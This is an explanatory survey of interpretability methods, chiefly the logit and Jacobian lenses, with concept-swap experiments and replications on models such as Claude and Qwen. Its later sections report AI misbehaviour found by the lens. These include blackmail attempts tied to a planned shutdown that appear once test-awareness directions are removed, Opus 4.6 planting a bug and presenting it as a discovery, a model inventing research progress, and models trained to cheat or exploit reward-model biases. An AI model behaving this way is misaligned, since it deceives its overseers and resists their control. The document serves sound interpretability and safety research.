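A safer method is to have another model propose the edits and then measure their effects. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an agent that looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers to real users and runs 5–15 experiments on each case. Because answers vary from run to run, the agent compares how often the behaviour occurs with and without an edit.

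In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. The original names had caused the error. An investigation costs about $1–2. Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured outcomes but not the agent's written explanations, many of which they expect to be partly wrong.

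### Objections and replies

Advice that takes someone just past the boundary can fail when the model changes. Suppose B raises income to 0.46, which would give a score of 0.02 under the old model. Meanwhile, the bank has retrained its model, which now requires income and savings to total 1.1 instead of 1. B's score is now −0.18, and the bank refuses again. Wachter and colleagues promise only advice based on the current model. The bank could aim for a score of 0.3 instead of 0, so that B would still be approved after this particular change, but B would then need 0.4 more income instead of 0.25. Testing the advice on retrained copies of the old model might also show how easily it fails, though these copies can't account for new data.

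The search also treats the inputs as independent, though they often aren't. If B borrows 0.25 to increase savings by 0.25, debt rises too and the score reaches only −0.25. Wachter and colleagues reply that an accurate causal model is very hard to build and to explain to lay people. They add that people can use counterfactuals to find errors in their records, where a mistake in one entry need not affect the others. This is a good reply for someone checking a record, but not for someone planning what to do next. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* cites later research showing that workable advice must account for causal relationships between features.

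A third objection is that one counterfactual can leave out most of a model's reasons. Telling B to earn 0.25 more is correct, but it doesn't show that savings count just as much or that debt counts at all. A bank that chooses the distance measure can also influence which reason the applicant hears. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several different counterfactuals, and they consider large-scale statistical analysis better than explanations of single decisions for uncovering discrimination.

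Even a complete set of counterfactuals would describe only how the decision depends on the input. Wachter and colleagues see this as an advantage for applicants, who rarely need to know more. Karvonen and colleagues likewise define an explanation as a testable claim about the model's behaviour, not its internal computation.

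## Averaged gradients that turn activations into words

A language model asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has may first identify the animal as a spider, although the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. A counterfactual explanation would not reveal this step. A natural language autoencoder might, but it needs a long training run and its descriptions often contain made-up details. Other researchers use a *lens*, a fixed calculation that turns an activation into a ranked list of single words.

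### The logit lens

The simplest version is the *logit lens*, which dates from 2020. It takes the residual-stream vector **h** at some layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

token scores = **U** · norm(**h**)

**U** is the unembedding, and "norm" is the usual rescaling before it. The highest-scoring words are the ones the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

*J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face tutorial, applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, given the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". From about layer 15, the top words are vague continuations such as "been" and "not". The words "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

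The logit lens assumes that every layer represents a concept by the same direction. This is roughly true near the end of the model, where few layers remain to change the vector. But suppose an early layer represents "spider" as (1, 0), and later layers respond by adding (−1, 1). The final vector is then (0, 1), which the unembedding maps to "spider". If the unembedding maps (1, 0) to the meaningless fragment "vah", the logit lens will return "vah" for the early layer, even though that layer already represents "spider". Most of the logit lens's output for early layers consists of meaningless fragments like this.

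### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which first converts a vector into the coordinates of the final layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on a text and pick a layer ℓ and a token position t.
2. Calculate how a small change in the vector there would change the final-layer vector at the same position and at every later position t′. Each of these tables of gradients is a Jacobian.
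3. Average the Jacobians over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The result is one square matrix **J** for each layer.
4. To read an activation, multiply it by **J** and then apply the unembedding as before.

In symbols,

**J**_ℓ = average of ∂**h**_final,t′ / ∂**h**_ℓ,t over texts and positions with t′ ≥ t

token scores = **U** · norm(**J**_ℓ**h**)

In the two-dimensional example, **J** turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so the early layer now gives "spider". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

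The gradient for a single prompt mixes effects specific to that prompt with a more general tendency to say certain words. In a question about legs, pushing an activation towards "spider" makes the model more likely to write "8". In an article about gardens, the same push may make the model more likely to write "spider" itself. Averaging over unrelated texts dilutes the effect on "8", which depends on the question, but preserves the tendency to say "spider", which recurs across texts. The average therefore captures what an activation disposes the model to say when a suitable context arises, rather than its effect in a particular prompt. In the imaginary credit model, the gradient for income is 0 for applicant A and 2 for applicant B. The average of 1 correctly suggests that income tends to help, but it is wrong for both applicants.

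Including later positions matters too. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, gives the example of the name "Michael Jordan". The model retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. Versions of the lens that used only the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in numerical tests.

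On the spider prompt, the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22–24 of Gemma, several layers before the logit lens found the animal.

A third method, the *tuned lens*, trains a map for each layer to predict the model's final output. This training rewards the use of any clue to the answer, so the tuned lens tends to skip the intermediate steps. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked for the colour of a planet that the prompt described but did not name, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model. In tests on six kinds of prompt with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens found those steps more often than either of the other methods, even when averaged over only ten texts.

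### Exact maps for one prompt

An average over a thousand texts is only approximately right for any one of them. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) instead calculates a linear map that reproduces a model's output almost exactly, but only for one prompt.

The method treats the part of each calculation that makes it nonlinear as a constant. For example, Swish, a smoother relative of ReLU, multiplies a number x by sigmoid(x), which lies between 0 and 1. For x = 2, sigmoid(2) is about 0.88, so the output is 1.76. The ordinary gradient at that point is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18, which doesn't match the output. If we treat the 0.88 as a constant, the gradient is 0.88, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct 1.76.

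Golden froze the corresponding factors in the activation functions, the divisors in the normalisation layers and the attention weights. Many open models add no constants in their layers, so the final vector **y** is then a sum of matrices multiplied by the input tokens' vectors:

**y** = **J**₀**x**₀ + **J**₁**x**₁ + **J**₂**x**₂ + …

The error was about one part in a million at full numerical precision in models from several families. Singular value decomposition showed that a few directions account for most of each matrix. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", many of the strongest output directions corresponded to words about bridges and the local area, including the Golden Gate Bridge.

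Researchers have to recalculate this map for every prompt, and it fails even for slightly different inputs. With the 0.88 frozen, an input of 3 would give 2.64 instead of the correct 2.86. Like an attribution graph, the map takes the attention weights as given. The averaged map is less accurate but gives every word a fixed direction at each layer, which researchers can look for, remove or exchange in any prompt.

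### Swapping one concept for another

These directions are the rows of **U** · **J**, and Gurnee and colleagues used them to test whether the words on the lens's lists play a part in the computation. To swap "spider" for "ant", they measured how much of each direction an activation contained and exchanged the two amounts. If the amounts were 5 and 1, the change would be

**h** → **h** − 4**v**_spider + 4**v**_ant

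and the rest of the activation would stay the same. In Sonnet 4.5, this changed the answer to "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

In Sonnet 4.5, swapping intermediate concepts such as "spider" took effect about 17% earlier than swapping answers such as "8" directly. This suggests that the "spider" direction does more than carry a little of "8". If that were all it did, the two swaps should take effect at the same layers. The outside reviewers accept this argument, but report that in Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

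If the model can reason with a concept, it should be able to use that concept for more than one purpose. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in questions about the country's capital, main language and continent, the model gave the answers for China. Across 16 such relations, the swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. At the original strength, it worked in 42 of the 48 trials with countries and none of the 48 with numbers. Either the model handles small numbers in another way, or it represents them by directions the lens does not find.

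The most informative swaps had no effect on some tasks. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text never named. For a Spanish passage, they got these results:

| Task | Normal result | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
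| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" appeared on the lens's lists about equally often in all four tasks, but mattered only for the first two. Results on eight passages followed the same pattern. The model must use another representation of the language to write, so a word on the list may have no influence on what the model is doing.

A test on line breaks gave a similar result. When Sonnet 4.5 only had to continue a text of fixed width, no character counts appeared on the lists, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When it was asked how long a line was, counts did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The lens would therefore have missed the counting mechanism that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku by studying its geometry.

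### Suppressing the readable part

The lens provides tens of thousands of directions, but only about 25 are noticeably active at once. Gurnee and colleagues therefore approximated each activation as a sum of a few of these directions, much as a sparse autoencoder does with its features. The part they could read this way never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions could explain.

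To find out how much it matters, they derived directions for unstated concepts without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. The readable part typically accounted for 10–15% of a direction's variance. Swapping only that part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger remainder did so on 28%, or 6% when the researchers also stopped later layers from rebuilding the readable part.

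They then removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token, except those for the words the model was most likely to write next. Removing them across a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. Sonnet 4.5 remained about as good at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and copying answers out of a text, but its summaries, translations and sonnets became much worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. On school mathematics problems, it did better if it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results in its activations.

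Gurnee and colleagues compare the readable part to the information that people can consciously access, meaning they can report it and reason with it. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

### Unspoken reactions in safety tests

Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything in a version of Anthropic's blackmail test, the lens's lists included "leverage" as the model read about an executive's affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about its planned shutdown. But by then the lists had also included "fake" and "fictional".

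The researchers removed the directions for 28 words and fragments of this second kind, such as "fake" and "simulation", from the middle and later layers. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13 in 180.

The model may have behaved well partly because it had recognised the test. However, removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write words such as "scenario", and once it has written that it is in a test, it may act accordingly. The experiment therefore does not fully separate the effect of silently recognising the test from the effect of writing about it. In roughly 50 of the unaltered runs, the model made no such remark and did not blackmail anyone, so the remarks are probably not the whole explanation. Even with the directions removed, the model refused to blackmail anyone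 in over 90% of runs.

In other transcripts, the lens helped explain puzzling behaviour. An auditing agent gave Opus 4.5 invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored the results and made up research progress instead. The words "fake", "injection" and "fraud" dominated the lens's lists at the search results, which suggests the model had taken them for a *prompt injection*, text planted to manipulate a model. In a coding session, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared at the comma where it changed course, and "fake" at the word "add", before its text contained any hint of deception.

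These words are easy to overinterpret. When Opus 4.6 silently corrected a tool's wrong result, "hiding" appeared before that result had arrived. The researchers attribute this to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. Someone who had not read the prompt could have mistaken the word for a sign of dishonest intent.

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the lens to an automated auditor that had to judge 18 claims about six transcripts. On four of the transcripts, it scored about as well as an auditor with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). On the one in which Opus 4.6 unexpectedly answered in Russian, it scored 6.0 out of 10, compared with 9.9 for the NLA, because no Russian words appeared in the lens readings before "vodka". The correct answers came from the earlier NLA study, which gave the NLA an advantage, and the auditor saw readings from only one layer. Still, the lens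 probably did miss something, because that study had shown that the Russian answer did not depend on "vodka".

### Models trained to misbehave and to reflect

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lens on two models with known faults. The first was trained on synthetic documents about cheating on coding tasks, then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. They gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, such as checking credit-card numbers, and made its answer begin with "I". The lens's lists at that word were full of terms like "fake", "secretly" and "trick", which hardly ever appeared for a normal model. Later safety training reduced the signal but did not remove it.

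The terms were already common after the model was trained on the documents and before any reinforcement learning, so they may partly reflect the subject of the documents rather than an intention to deceive. The lens showed nothing unusual on requests unrelated to coding.

Like the model in the NLA auditing game, the second model exploited the biases of reward models. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its answers, even when the question was as unrelated as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared for a comparison model, and they were in neither logit-lens word list for the faulty model. This is impressive, but the researchers knew which words to count, while an auditor would see them among ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant". Training on a narrow subject may also leave a stronger trace than a fault that arises naturally.

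If the model reasons with concepts it is disposed to talk about, changing what it would say should change how it acts. To test this, the researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles that applied to the situation. They never trained it on how to continue the task. On a test in which an agent had planted a software bug and had to report on its work, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody asked the model to reflect. After the training, words such as "honestly" and "ethical" appeared more often on the lens's lists. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's score at 0.25.

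In a second test, the model was given hidden instructions to deceive users. The training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the directions raised it only to 0.23, so part of the improvement must have come from changes outside the chosen list of words.

### What a list of words leaves out

The lens has a direction only for concepts that are single tokens, so in the blackmail test it could show only the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a *template lens* for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages leading up to it, averaged the activations just before the word, and adjusted the average to emphasize what distinguished that word from others. Swapping the "Tchaikovsky" template with the "Beethoven" one changed the model's answer about the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". But like the tuned lens, this lens sometimes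 skips the intermediate steps and shows the answer.

A list also doesn't show how concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a correct answer or to a claim the model is about to reject. Some lists make no sense to a human reader. Routine processing can bypass the readable part, so a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass it too. Finding nothing worrying is therefore only weak evidence of safety, as with attribution graphs.

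### Replications and improved lenses

The outside review found the evidence for a shared store of intermediate results convincing and reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. It describes the lens as a rough approximation to that store, likely to produce many false positives, and so recommends using it to suggest hypotheses. It also reports an early finding of its own, that Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared when Qwen read ambiguous sentences and seemed to affect how it interpreted them.

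A reader of the review then tested whether the lens could detect when Qwen2.5-7B had silently followed a hint. The detector scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method based on word counts in the transcript, a gain too small to meet the target set in advance. The lens did not produce the false alarms the review had predicted, but this was one small test.

A newcomer to the field tried and failed to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens on the two smallest GPT-2 models. The test compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger. Using five times as many texts did not help.

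Predicting the next token is a poor test of a method meant to find intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues found that their Jacobian lens predicted the next token less accurately than the logit lens at most layers of Sonnet 4.5. A second result on GPT-2 is harder to dismiss, because the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, where its averaging over later positions should help. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and nobody has shown that such small models keep intermediate results in the same way as larger ones. Even so, the failure is a good reason not to assume that the Jacobian lens works on every model.

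The lens also worked poorly in early layers. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lists were mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether those layers contained nothing readable or the lens failed to read what was there. *R-Lens* supports the second explanation. It replaces the ordinary gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which reduces the errors that build up on the way back through many layers.

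| Token in the prompt | Concept | First layer, R-lens | First layer, Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| sushi | Japan | 2 | 14 |
| Jordan | basketball | 4 | 20 |
| aganst (misspelled) | against | 4 | never |

These examples could be mere word associations, so the developers also removed the directions for intermediate concepts from the activations. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens's directions reduced accuracy on two-step questions more than removing the other lenses' directions. The R-lens was no better than the other lenses at finding concepts on the smallest models, but its advantage generally grew with model size.

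In October 2026 Anthropic described a further version, the J++ lens. It addresses another source of noise: some token positions have erratic gradients that spoil the average. The method groups similar activations at each layer, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad groups. It also adopts the R-lens's changes and filters out meaningless words. The result is still one matrix per layer, and in Anthropic's tests it found intermediate steps more reliably than the Jacobian lens or the R-lens.
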